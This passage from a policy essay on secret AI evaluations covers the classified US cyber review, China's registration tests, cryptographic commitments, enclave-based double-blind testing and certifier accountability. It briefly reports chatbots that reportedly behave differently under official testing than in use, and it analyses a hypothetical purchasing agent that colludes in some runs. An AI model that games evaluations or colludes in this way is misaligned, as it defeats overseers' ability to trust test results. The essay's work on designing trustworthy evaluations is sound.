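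OpenAI had a milder experience that month. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, agreed to offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organisations at first. De Mooy says the restricted release lasted two weeks and included roughly 100 approved organisations. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to the Biden administration, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based". Khan isn't a neutral observer, but the government had published nothing that would answer his criticism.

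The American review is not formally a certification test, since no developer needs the government's approval. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that it works as compulsory pre-approval in practice. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that a real licensing scheme would need a statute and that courts would quickly stop one without it. Both could be right, because a court can strike down a licensing rule but can do little to help a company that has ninety minutes to switch off its product.

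According to the Cato Institute, Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on AI, has indicated that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate". A developer who has heard that will find it hard to see the review as optional, and has nearly as strong a claim to know the criteria as a licence applicant.

### Classified, or only unpublished?

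The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, though it doesn't require the government to publish the framework. On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished, but wouldn't describe it. The official said that documents might be unclassified, but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the next day that only participating companies would get the details. White House staff were explaining the framework to companies in private meetings, and companies that weren't invited knew nothing about its contents. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

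| Material | Does the order classify it? | What the government has done with it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber benchmarks and threshold | Yes | Kept them secret |
| Text of the framework | No | Briefed selected companies; refused to give it to the public |
| Names of trusted partners | No | Told the AI companies concerned; refused to give them to the public |
| Legal authority for the scheme | No | Withheld the one record it cites on the subject |
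| Results of reviews | Probably, in part | May share them with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |

These private briefings would break the educational testers' rule that all candidates get the same information. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Their exclusion may matter less because the framework reportedly covers only closed models, whose code the developer keeps to itself. But a start-up deciding whether to release its next model openly would want to know what the framework involves for closed models, which is information its larger competitors already have.

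### The request for the records

Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the records on 7 August and sued them on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. It requested the text of the framework, the names of the participants, the terms on which they took part, and the legal authority, but not the classified benchmarks and thresholds. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), Protect Democracy asks the court to act quickly, arguing that new models were already going through the review and that the records would become less useful with each release.

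On 30 October the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director replied for all four agencies that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in total, and would not release any part of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The government did supply an index of what it was withholding, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes.

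| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners, June to September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers national security. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, in this case a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. Exemption 4 is for confidential business information, and exemption 5 for privileged material such as legal advice and presidential communications.

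The claim under exemption 1 seems to conflict with what the official said in August, because that exemption protects only properly classified information. The official may have been wrong, or the government may have classified the framework afterwards. American rules allow an agency to classify a document after somebody has requested it, under stricter conditions than usual. If the whole framework is now classified, employees of AI companies generally need a security clearance to read the rules that their employers have agreed to follow.

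The government has a better argument for hiding the trusted partners' names. It says the names came from confidential customer lists, and attackers could use a list of companies with early access to a powerful hacking tool to choose targets. Neither reason justifies withholding the selection criteria, which the government could publish without naming anyone.

On legal authority, the government pointed to a draft dated nine days before the signed order. Exemption 5 normally protects lawyers' advice on a draft, but the result is that nobody outside the government can read its legal case for the scheme. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wrote to the White House to ask for the framework. Tim Harper of the group told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

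A finished framework that agencies apply to companies differs from legal advice. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the Obama administration to release an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that it had withheld as a presidential communication. The government had circulated the directive widely and was using it as policy, and the judge objected to governing by secret law. Protect Democracy could cite that decision against exemption 5, but it would still have to defeat the claims under exemptions 1 and 3. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of the exemptions by 6 November.

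### What the secrecy protects

According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*, the White House has argued that parts of the evaluation must stay secret because national security tests may contain classified information. Hickok, a critic of the order, explains more fully that adversaries who could study the benchmark could work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. That argument doesn't obviously justify hiding how long a review lasts or who can ask for one.

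The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts secrecy for anything that would help somebody carry out a cyberattack, but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for evaluating one. This seems right for general criteria. An attacker would gain little from reading that a model is covered once it can break into a well-defended company network without human help, but far more from a list of the software flaws that the tests look for.

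De Mooy, an adviser to the Ethical Tech Project, also concedes that some technical detail should stay classified. She wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, and to promptly announce any restriction that results from a review. She would also limit the possible outcomes to a short list, such as release, release with conditions or a delay of fixed length. These measures would not reveal any test tasks.

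The White House publishes terms when it chooses to. After a meeting on 3 December with companies that had signed a separate voluntary AI safety accord, it announced that the companies would hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Secrecy also makes it hard for the government to rebut charges of favouritism. The Cato Institute observes that people may suspect politics whether the government clears a model or blocks it. Anthropic's case is open to that suspicion because the administration was already in open conflict with the company, and the defence secretary had boasted of throwing it out of his building "forever". The export controls may have been unrelated to that conflict, since they lasted less than three weeks, which is short for a punishment. But as long as the standard is secret,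 neither Anthropic nor the government can show whether the company was held to a stricter one than OpenAI.

Developers' accounts of the process give little detail. OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Altman was better informed than most critics of the process because his company had gone through it, but he also has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the reviewers. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or reveal whether a company took part, so nobody else can judge what the review of Astra produced.

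A developer may not learn much from the review. Hickok points out that staff without a security clearance may never find out how their own model scored. The engineers who would have to fix a dangerous capability might then know only that their model was covered. The European Commission, by contrast, must give a model's provider the exact grounds for a restriction.

### Did CAISI stop publishing?

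CAISI, the government centre that evaluated DeepSeek, had been the main US government source of public test results. De Mooy and Hickok both repeat a news report that, days after the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, so they are not independent sources for this claim.

If the administration did give such an instruction, it can't have been a complete and lasting ban, because CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July. The administration may have dropped the instruction or applied it only to some models. In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor had also published findings on American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

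Publishing only the assessments of foreign models would mislead readers even if every assessment were accurate. They would learn about the weaknesses of Chinese models but have nothing to compare them with, much as readers of a leaderboard see only the variant a company chose to release. CAISI wouldn't be breaking a promise, though, because the Congressional Research Service notes that earlier agreements giving NIST access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models didn't provide for public transparency about the tests.

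### China's registration tests

Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has generally had to put it through a security assessment and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This requirement applies to services that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes most general chatbots.

The country's cybersecurity standards committee explained how to do the assessment in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, published in February 2024. A very similar national standard took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, from inciting subversion of the state to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. The company has to write three banks of questions and test its model on a sample from each.

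| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that might draw out harmful content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

A model that refused every question would meet the first of these last two requirements but fail the second. The questions it has to answer include some about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass with a model that refuses all political questions.

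Because the thresholds are public, a company can also calculate its chances of passing. With a random sample of 300 questions, a model that refuses 97% of the forbidden questions has about a 98% chance of meeting the 95% requirement, and a model that refuses 93% has about a 10% chance. An American developer can't make this calculation for the classified benchmark.

A company that writes its own questions can write easy ones, so officials also test the model themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they put batches of questions to each model that the company didn't know beforehand. An employee of one company said that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company asked its competitors what had worked for them, made adjustments by guesswork, and passed on the second attempt after several months. The loan applicants in Ghalme and colleagues' paper responded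 in the same way when the bank hid its rule.

A developer at another company told the paper that models have to answer questions during the official test, but that nobody is watching once they go live. If that is common, Chinese chatbots are passing the refusal test somewhat as Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests, by behaving differently during the test than in normal use. Each story comes from a single anonymous source, and officials may have changed their methods since 2024.

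The Chinese standard is also less precise than its percentages make it look. One of its 31 risks is damage to the national image, and an official may well find such damage in an answer that the company thought harmless. A company can therefore conclude that it meets every number in the standard and still fail when an official does the counting.

### The two systems, layer by layer

| Layer | American review | Chinese registration |
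|---|---|---|
| Existence of the test | Scheme public; reviews of particular models may be secret | Public |
| Criterion and threshold | Only the subject, advanced cyber capabilities, is public | Risks and percentages public; some risks vague |
| Test design | Classified | Public for the company's own test |
| Scenario distribution | Classified | Minimum number of questions per risk public; the officials' mix undisclosed |
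| Individual questions and answer key | Classified | Written by the company for its own test; undisclosed for the officials' test |
| Results | No duty to publish | Regulator lists registered services, but not scores or failures |
| Tester's identity | Agencies named in the order | Regulator and its local offices |

The Chinese and American governments both keep their test questions secret, as most defenders of secret tests would want. They differ mainly over the criterion, because a Chinese company knows much more than an American one about what will stop its product. Some of the published Chinese rules concern political censorship. Although publishing such rules doesn't make them good, it lets people outside China read them and object.

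The American government could publish its criterion without adopting anything else from the Chinese system. It tests for cyber capabilities, which are easier to define than damage to the national image, and it already says it has a threshold. Deciding what happens to a model that crosses that threshold may be harder, because publishing the decision would commit the government to treating the next company the same way.

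## What can cryptography prove about a secret test?

A government could prove that it applies the same secret threshold to every AI company without revealing the threshold. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) proposed tools for this kind of problem in *Accountable Algorithms*. They had in mind software that makes official decisions, such as choosing which taxpayers to audit, when publishing the rule would help people evade it. They argue that publishing the rule wouldn't remove every doubt anyway, because a taxpayer who has read it may still suspect that an official ignored it and singled her out.

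Kroll and colleagues want such systems to have procedural regularity, meaning that the authority announces a set of rules and applies them consistently. Cryptography can prove that an authority fixed its rules in advance and followed them, even if the rules stay secret, but it can't prove that the rules are good.

### A protocol for the purchasing agent

Suppose the tester has a bank of 1,000 simulated markets and tests each applicant on 100 of them. The tester could combine Kroll and colleagues' tools with isolated hardware in five steps.

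| Step | Misconduct it prevents or exposes |
|---|---|
| 1. The tester publishes commitments to its scenario bank and scoring code | Changing the scenarios or the scoring after learning who has applied |
| 2. The developer publishes a commitment to its agent | Submitting one version and claiming the certificate for another |
| 3. A public random value selects 100 scenarios | Choosing scenarios that favour or harm a particular applicant |
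| 4. The test runs in a trusted execution environment | Copying the scenarios or the agent; reporting an invented result |
| 5. The tester later opens its commitments to retired scenarios | Using scenarios that don't fit the published design |

To make a commitment, the tester puts each scenario through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. It publishes the string and keeps the scenario. Kroll and colleagues compare this to putting a document in a sealed envelope, since nobody can read the scenario from the string and the tester can't change the scenario without breaking the match. In symbols, the commitment is

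*c* = *H*(*s*, *r*),

where *H* is the hash function, *s* is the scenario and *r* is a long random number that acts as the key. To open the commitment, the tester releases *s* and *r*, and anyone can recompute *c*. Without *r*, a developer who suspected that scenario 37 was a port closure in Rotterdam could write out the likely versions, hash each one and look for a match.

The tester should commit to each scenario separately, so that it can open the retired ones and keep the rest sealed. It also needs to publish a single numbered set of commitments in a place with a reliable date, such as a newspaper or the Federal Register, as Kroll and colleagues suggest. Otherwise it could publish several sets and later open whichever suited it.

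A tester might refuse to open a commitment, or claim to have lost the key. Observers would know something was wrong but not what. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could assume the missing file would have hurt the tester's case, much as American courts can when a party destroys evidence. A certifier could annul any failure that depended on a scenario the tester couldn't open.

The developer's commitment covers its agent's weights, instructions and settings. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a developer may have a commercial reason to submit one version of a model for testing and sell another. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about the model. A commitment can serve as this identifier, and it also prevents the developer from attaching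 the same identifier to a different model. But if the agent runs on the developer's own servers after certification, customers still can't tell which version they are using unless those servers can prove what software they run.

### Drawing the scenarios

The draw has to come after both commitments. If it came first, the tester could fill the selected places in the bank with unusually hard markets.

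The tester also must not control the draw. An agent that colludes in 2% of the scenarios would fail a fair draw 32% of the time. A hostile tester could raise that to about 98% by running ten draws in private and reporting only the worst, even though every scenario was genuine and scored correctly.

Kroll and colleagues propose that the software derive all its random choices from one recorded seed, so that others can reproduce the draw. The seed could come from a public source. When they wrote, the best-known was a NIST "beacon" that published new random numbers every few minutes. Some people distrusted it because the National Security Agency had very likely exploited a back door in an earlier NIST standard for generating random numbers. A developer whose model the NSA was reviewing would have reason to distrust it too.

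One solution is to mix the beacon's number with one from the tester and one from the developer. The result is unpredictable as long as one of the three is random and independent of the others. The tester and the developer should commit to their numbers before the beacon publishes its own, because whoever chose last could otherwise steer the result. Either could still spoil a draw it disliked by refusing to reveal its number. If the developer refuses, the certifier could count that as a failed attempt, and if the tester refuses, another tester could take over the case.

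A tester that controls the queue can manipulate the test even if the seed is fair. Once it knows the seed, it can work out which scenarios each place in the queue will get and move a favoured applicant to a place with easy ones. Kroll and colleagues therefore propose fixing the order of decisions before anyone knows the seed.

### Running the test in isolated hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the computer's operator can't look into. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware encrypts the enclave's memory with keys the operator never has and detects attempts to tamper with that memory.

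The people who send data to an enclave also need to know what software it is running. Trask and colleagues explain how they can check:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to sign messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of its software and signs the list. This signed report is called an attestation.
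3. Each party compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to, and sends its data only if they match. It also supplies a fresh random number for the report to include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.

A matching hash shows only that the enclave is running a particular file. To know what that file does, someone has to rebuild it from published source code and get the same hash.

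In the purchasing-agent test, the enclave would check the agent and the selected scenarios against the public commitments, run the hundred markets and sign the verdict. It could also publish a commitment to the encrypted logs, so that a cleared expert who opened them during an appeal would know that nobody had edited them. She should get the same number of flags if she rescored the logs, even though the agent might behave differently if she ran it again.

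The simulated rivals would have to run inside the enclave too. If the tester rented them from an AI company over the internet, that company would see their side of every negotiation.

When the tester retires some scenarios, a public draw should decide which ones to open. Otherwise, the tester could show outsiders only its best work. If 50 of the 1,000 scenarios use a wrong reference price, a random sample of 100 has a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them, though a reader would still have to notice the mistake.

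### Google's double-blind pilot

Google DeepMind and its partners tried the hardware part of such a protocol in August 2026. The evaluators were the Singapore AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a non-profit institute for AI auditing. The non-profit OpenMined supplied the PySyft software, and the benchmark organisation MLCommons supplied AVERI's prompts.

The pilot addressed what Bucknall and colleagues call the mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something that the other wants to keep secret. Testing through the company's own interface exposes the prompts to the company. Bucknall and colleagues say this is why OpenAI's o3 was tested on only the "semi-private" questions of the ARC-AGI benchmark and not the fully hidden set. The alternative is for the company to hand over its model's weights, but Trask and colleagues know of no case in which a company gave an outside evaluator the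 unencrypted weights of a frontier model to protect a benchmark.

AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on prompts that no model had processed. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and graded them itself. The Singapore institute ran a separate test with its own prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

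| | Google | The evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Could see | Hidden |
| Prompts and answers | Hidden | Could see |
| Software in the enclave | Could see its own code | Could see part of Google's code |

The table shows the intended arrangement. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that it was meant to hide both the prompts and the model's answers from Google.

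Each side's code may contain trade secrets, but the other side needs to know that the code won't send its data out. Trask and colleagues let each party black out the sensitive parts of its code, provided those parts use only operations from an approved list. The list could include adding two arrays of numbers, but not opening a network connection. PySyft runs the code only after both parties have approved it.

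No score for the model became public. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a digest of AI policy news, AVERI gave Google a confidential report and took no payment. The technical report describes no public commitment to the prompts and no public random draw. The pilot is therefore evidence that an evaluator can hide a test from a developer, but it gives the public no new way to check the evaluator.

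### What Google's own cloud leaves to trust

In the pilot, the enclave ran on an Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. An enclave's guarantees normally depend on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding against the user. This is a fairly safe assumption when the cloud provider has no stake in the test, but Google also owned the model and so had the most to gain from reading the prompts.

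Announcing the pilot, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report, which they co-wrote, is more careful and gives three reasons for caution:

- The engineers couldn't rebuild Gemini's software entirely from open-source parts in the time they had. Some of Google's code was therefore neither open to inspection nor limited to the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
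- Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system but can't rebuild an identical copy, because the build uses private signing keys. An external party has validated the build process.
- Google's own services sign and verify the attestation. If they wrongly vouched for altered software, AVERI might have had no independent way to find out.

None of this is evidence that Google looked at the prompts. The arrangement makes an accidental leak much less likely than an ordinary promise not to keep logs would, and accidents are a large part of the contamination problem. But it offers weaker protection against a company determined to cheat than Google's announcement implies, and a certifier has to plan for such a company.

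A certifier could verify the chip's signature itself or use another company's cloud. A 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute ran on Microsoft's cloud, though it used only an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows of a public dataset. If Gemini were moved to a competitor's cloud, Google would have to rely on the enclave to protect the model's weights from that competitor. A neutral host may be hard to find, since several of the largest cloud companies also sell AI models.

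Whoever sets up the enclave can also switch it off. If that is the developer, the certifier should record every interrupted test as an attempt, because the developer might stop tests it expects to fail.

### What it costs

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, but they took this figure from Nvidia, which sells the chips, and didn't measure it in the pilot. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured a much higher overhead on the same kind of hardware. The number of tokens (pieces of text) processed per second fell by 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, both open models. At those rates, a test that normally takes ten hours would take between twelve and thirteen. The overhead of an enclave varies by model and workload, so neither set of figures predicts the overhead for a purchasing-agent test, but even a 21%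 slowdown seems acceptable for a test that leads to a certificate.

The main constraint was people's time. Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the bottleneck, but don't report how many hours or how much money they took. A certifier that tested many agents could reuse the same contract and reviewed software, so each test after the first few should take less work.

Size is a harder problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on a single chip, whereas the largest models need many machines. Nvidia's newer Blackwell hardware can encrypt the connections between several chips in one system, but Trask and colleagues list encrypted clusters as future work. A simulated market with dozens of AI rivals might need such a cluster even if the agent under test were small.

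### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. In the standard example, two millionaires use one to find out which of them is richer, and neither learns how much the other has. The proof relies on mathematics, so nobody has to trust a chip maker or a cloud company.

Kroll and colleagues apply this to separate commitments to the decision rule, the information about a particular case and the outcome. The authority can then prove that applying the hidden rule to the hidden information gives the hidden outcome. In the purchasing-agent test, the rule would be the scoring code, the information would be the logs of the hundred runs and the outcome would be the verdict. Anyone could confirm, without reading the logs, that the code flagged three runs.

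That proof would not show that the logs were genuine. To show this, the tester would also have to prove that the committed agent produced every message in them, which means proving each step of the model's computation. Kroll and colleagues warn that their methods can be inefficient for some applications, and large AI models are especially demanding. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a related system that proves facts about how a developer trained a model. The system worked only for logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and the computation needed to produce proofs was the main obstacle to extending it. For now, a certifier would probably do better to run the agent in an enclave and use zero-knowledge proofs only for the scoring.

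Researchers have designed similar systems for government secrets. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* deals with court orders for surveillance, which have to be kept secret from the suspect. In its system, judges, police and technology companies publish commitments to what they have done, prove that their actions are consistent, and calculate overall statistics without pooling their records. The cryptography ran efficiently, probably in part because checking court orders takes far less computation than running an AI model. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes public audits in which even the rules are secret and nobody can backdate a record.

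American agencies could use such a system to prove that they had applied the same threshold to Anthropic and OpenAI, but they would first have to write it as a rule that a computer can apply. If the director of the NSA decides each case by judgment, a commitment could prove when he made each decision but not that he treated similar cases the same way.

### Correct procedure, wrong answers

Zero-knowledge proofs can rule out some kinds of bias. Kroll and colleagues give the example of proving that a person's credit score would have been the same if their gender were reversed. A tester could similarly prove that its scoring code would give the same verdict if the developer's name were different. This would rule out code that favoured a client by name, but not a scenario bank full of markets that happened to suit the client's agent.

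Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that cryptographic certification protocols can fail when their assumptions do not hold in practice.

Even a protocol that worked perfectly wouldn't catch the tester's mistakes. If the tester left delivery charges out of its answer key, the commitment would still match when opened, the draw would still be fair, and the enclave would run the faulty test on every agent exactly as written. The commitment would help only after somebody noticed the error, by preventing the tester from quietly replacing the answer key and denying that it had ever been wrong.

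## Which institutions can hold a secret tester to account?

Cryptography can show that a tester followed its own procedure, but somebody has to read the questions to notice that they leave out something important, such as delivery charges. A certifier could divide its work among separate bodies, invite inspectors, pay for a second test, publish old scenarios or report to a legislature. The choice determines who can examine the test and which mistakes they are likely to find.

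### Dividing the work

Cruz and Aji propose an Olympiad for language models run by four separate groups. A steering committee would set the rules, a task committee would choose the problems and keep them secret, operators would run the models, and another team would analyse the results. Problem writers couldn't enter a model in the same round, just as contributors to the international school Olympiads may not train contestants.

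The same division would make favouritism harder in the purchasing-agent test. A scenario writer who wanted to help a friend's start-up couldn't control which scenarios its agent received, and an operator couldn't rewrite them. The division would do less to catch honest mistakes, because operators run whatever the writers give them. The College Board sponsored the exam with the faulty pyramid question and ETS ran it, but neither noticed the fault.

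Cruz and Aji also want the organisers to decide in advance how they will correct mistakes. If somebody finds a bug in the scoring, the organisers must disclose it, fix it and rerun every submission. Houston's school district avoided this kind of rerun when a teacher's score was wrong.

### What the ISO standards require

Two international standards already set rules for certifiers. ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products and services, and ISO/IEC 17024 covers bodies that certify people, such as welders. A purchasing agent is a product, but its certifier examines it much as one would examine a person, so both are relevant. The main requirements in the 2012 editions are:

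| | ISO/IEC 17065 (products) | ISO/IEC 17024 (people) |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | The certifier may not make the product or advise applicants on it | The certifier must treat training its own candidates as a threat to impartiality |
| Public criteria | Evaluation procedures; rules for granting and refusing certificates | Scope of the certificate; everything a candidate needs before applying |
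| Decision | Someone who didn't carry out the evaluation | Someone who didn't examine or train the candidate |
| Appeals | Someone who wasn't involved in the original decision | The same |
| Exam security | No equivalent | The certifier must keep exams secure and regularly check that they are fair, valid and reliable |

ISO/IEC 17065 also requires a certifier to explain a refusal to the applicant. Reporting only "fail" would break this rule, but describing what the agent did in the flagged runs would probably satisfy it.

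The impartiality rules address a problem that AI testing already has. Truong and colleagues point out that Scale AI sells training data to developers and also ranks models on its private SEAL tests. If the data resembles the tests, Scale's customers' models will score higher than they deserve. Scale doesn't certify models, so the standards don't bind it, but a certifier in the same position might have to give up one of the two businesses.

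These standards regulate how a certifier is organised. A certifier could meet every requirement in the table and still have ten wrong answers in its exam until it happened to find them in a regular check.

### Sending in an inspector

An outside reviewer who reads the test in confidence can read a random sample instead of the whole test. Suppose 5% of the scenarios in a large bank are faulty, and the reviewer reads 60 chosen at random. The chance that all 60 are sound is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 4.6%, so the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty scenario.

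She still has to recognise the fault. If a share *f* of the scenarios is faulty and she recognises each fault with probability *d*, her chance of finding at least one in *n* scenarios is

1 − (1 − *fd*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *f* at 5%, this gives:

| Share of faults she recognises | Chance of finding one in 60 scenarios | Scenarios needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 59 |
| Half | 78% | 119 |
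| One in eight | 31% | 478 |

FrontierMath's second reviewers seem to have caught roughly one in eight errors in 2024. The formula also assumes that a reviewer is equally likely to spot every fault. But a reviewer who habitually compares list prices will miss the delivery charges however many questions she reads, so two reviewers with different backgrounds are probably better than one who reads twice as much.

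A sample of 60 scenarios is fairly good at catching the most harmful faults. If 5% of the scenarios wrongly flag honest agents, about 88% of honest agents will fail, and a competent reviewer will very likely find out why. If 1% do, only about 8% of honest agents will fail, and her sample has a 45% chance of including a faulty scenario. She would need to sample 299 scenarios to raise that chance to 95%.

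If a bank of 1,000 scenarios has 50 faults, a sample of 60 will contain three on average, and the other 47 will stay in use. The certifier should therefore decide beforehand what to do when a fault is found, such as reviewing the whole bank and recent failures.

The tester must not choose the sample of scenarios to be reviewed. A public random draw would be enough. The reviewer should also be free to publish how many scenarios she read and how many were faulty, since these counts reveal nothing about the scenarios' content. Otherwise, the public may learn as little as it did from AVERI's test of Gemini, which AVERI reported only to Google.

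### Three tests in use

NIST has tested face recognition software for two decades on photographs that developers never see. Any developer can take part by sending its software to NIST, which runs it on its own computers. NIST publishes its protocols, each product's error rates and analyses of where the software fails.

Secret data can help outsiders too if the tester answers their questions. In 2019 NIST used about 18 million photographs to examine 189 algorithms for demographic differences. It found, without having to release the photographs, that many of the algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and Black faces than for white ones. A certifier could likewise accept questions from researchers, such as whether agents collude more when suppliers are small, and run the analysis itself, though the researchers would still have to trust its labels.

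NIST's reputation partly makes up for this. Truong and colleagues rate it highly for organisational trust because it is a government body with no commercial stake in the results. But a neutral tester can still be inaccurate, and the celebrations that followed CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation suggest that people don't always see government testers as neutral.

Besides publishing the SAT's specifications, the College Board offers a check that NIST doesn't. Its ACES service lets a college study how well scores predicted its own students' grades. The college doesn't need to see the questions, because the grades are better evidence of whether the test works. Companies that buy certified purchasing agents could likewise check the certifier's predictions against their own records. But collusion is harder to observe than grades, and a buyer that profits from it has little reason to report it.

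MLCommons divides the prompts in its safety benchmark, AILuminate, into a practice set and a hidden set, each of which had about 12,000 prompts in the first version. It published the hazard categories and the five grades a model could receive. A model earned the highest grade only if fewer than 0.1% of its responses broke the rules. Developers can therefore prepare without seeing the official test. If a model does much better on the practice prompts than on the hidden ones, its developer may have trained on the practice prompts.

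An ensemble of AI models grades the responses, so a reviewer would have to check the graders as well as the prompts. MLCommons is an industry consortium, and its members include some of the companies whose models it grades. Their membership gives it access to expertise, but it would need strong rules to keep them from seeing the hidden prompts.

### A second tester, or many

A second tester with its own scenarios can check the first without seeing its test. This check works less well if developers can choose between the testers. A colluding agent that failed one test could take the other, which would help it as much as a retest that replaces the first result. Testers that compete for customers also have a reason to be lenient.

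If a certifier required a pass from both testers, an agent that colludes in 5% of runs would have about a 1.4% chance of passing, down from about 12% with one tester. But about 15% of agents that collude in only 1% of runs would fail. The certifier could instead let the first test decide and send a random sample of applicants to the second tester, to check whether the two testers disagree more often than chance would explain.

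*Benchmarking is Broken* goes further and proposes PeerBench, a network of many testers who check one another. A round lasts about a month:

1. Each tester deposits some money, writes a private test, publishes a commitment to it and runs the models.
2. A public random draw selects part of each test for immediate publication, and the other testers rerun that part.
3. At the end of the round, everyone publishes their whole test and retires it for good.
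4. The testers grade one another's tests for quality, and each model's final score is an average weighted by those grades.

If *s*<sub>v</sub> is a model's score on tester *v*'s test and *q*<sub>v</sub> is the quality grade of that test, the final score is

Σ *q*<sub>v</sub>*s*<sub>v</sub> / Σ *q*<sub>v</sub>.

With ten tests of equal quality, a tester who inflates a friend's score by 30 points raises the friend's average by only three points, and the inflated score looks suspicious next to the other nine. Testers whose reputation falls too low lose their deposit.

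Reputation, however, could discourage reviewers from reporting errors that most others have missed, which is the most valuable kind of reviewing. Under the proposal, a reviewer gains standing when her quality grades come close to the final consensus. Daniel Lowen would have lost standing for objecting to the pyramid question, because nearly everybody else thought it was sound. PeerBench could instead reward reviewers for errors that they can prove, whatever the consensus. The proposal leaves designing a collusion-resistant scoring system to future work, and its prototype has not yet shown that enough good testers would join.

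### Publishing old questions

Public questions have let outsiders find mistakes in benchmarks, and correcting them has changed how models compared. Cruz and Aji cite a corrected version of the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected version. A certifier using the original would have treated the two models as equally good.

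The LLM Olympiad would release its problems, scoring code and harness two to four weeks after announcing the results. Cruz and Aji propose a pilot with 5 to 10 tasks, and would count it as a success only if at least one independent group could reproduce some of the results or run a new model through the harness. They would list models that organisers run themselves separately from those that stay on a company's servers, because the company could secretly change its model or route requests elsewhere. They haven't yet run the pilot.

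An Olympiad gives all its entrants the same new questions. If the purchasing-agent certifier tested 50 applicants a year separately, on 100 scenarios each, and published every scenario after one use, it would need 5,000 new scenarios annually. If it tested all 50 at a single event, it would need 100. But a developer whose agent was ready just after the event would have to wait for the next one. Cruz and Aji's schedule takes 13 to 18 weeks from the call for tasks to the end of the evaluation, so the same organisers could run about three events a year unless the events overlapped.

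The certifier could also publish only a tenth of its bank each year. With a bank of 1,000 scenarios, it would have to replace 100 a year, and outsiders would regularly get a sample to criticise. They might find a mistake years after it caused an agent to fail, which is a good reason to record which scenarios each agent received.

### Legislatures and inspectors general

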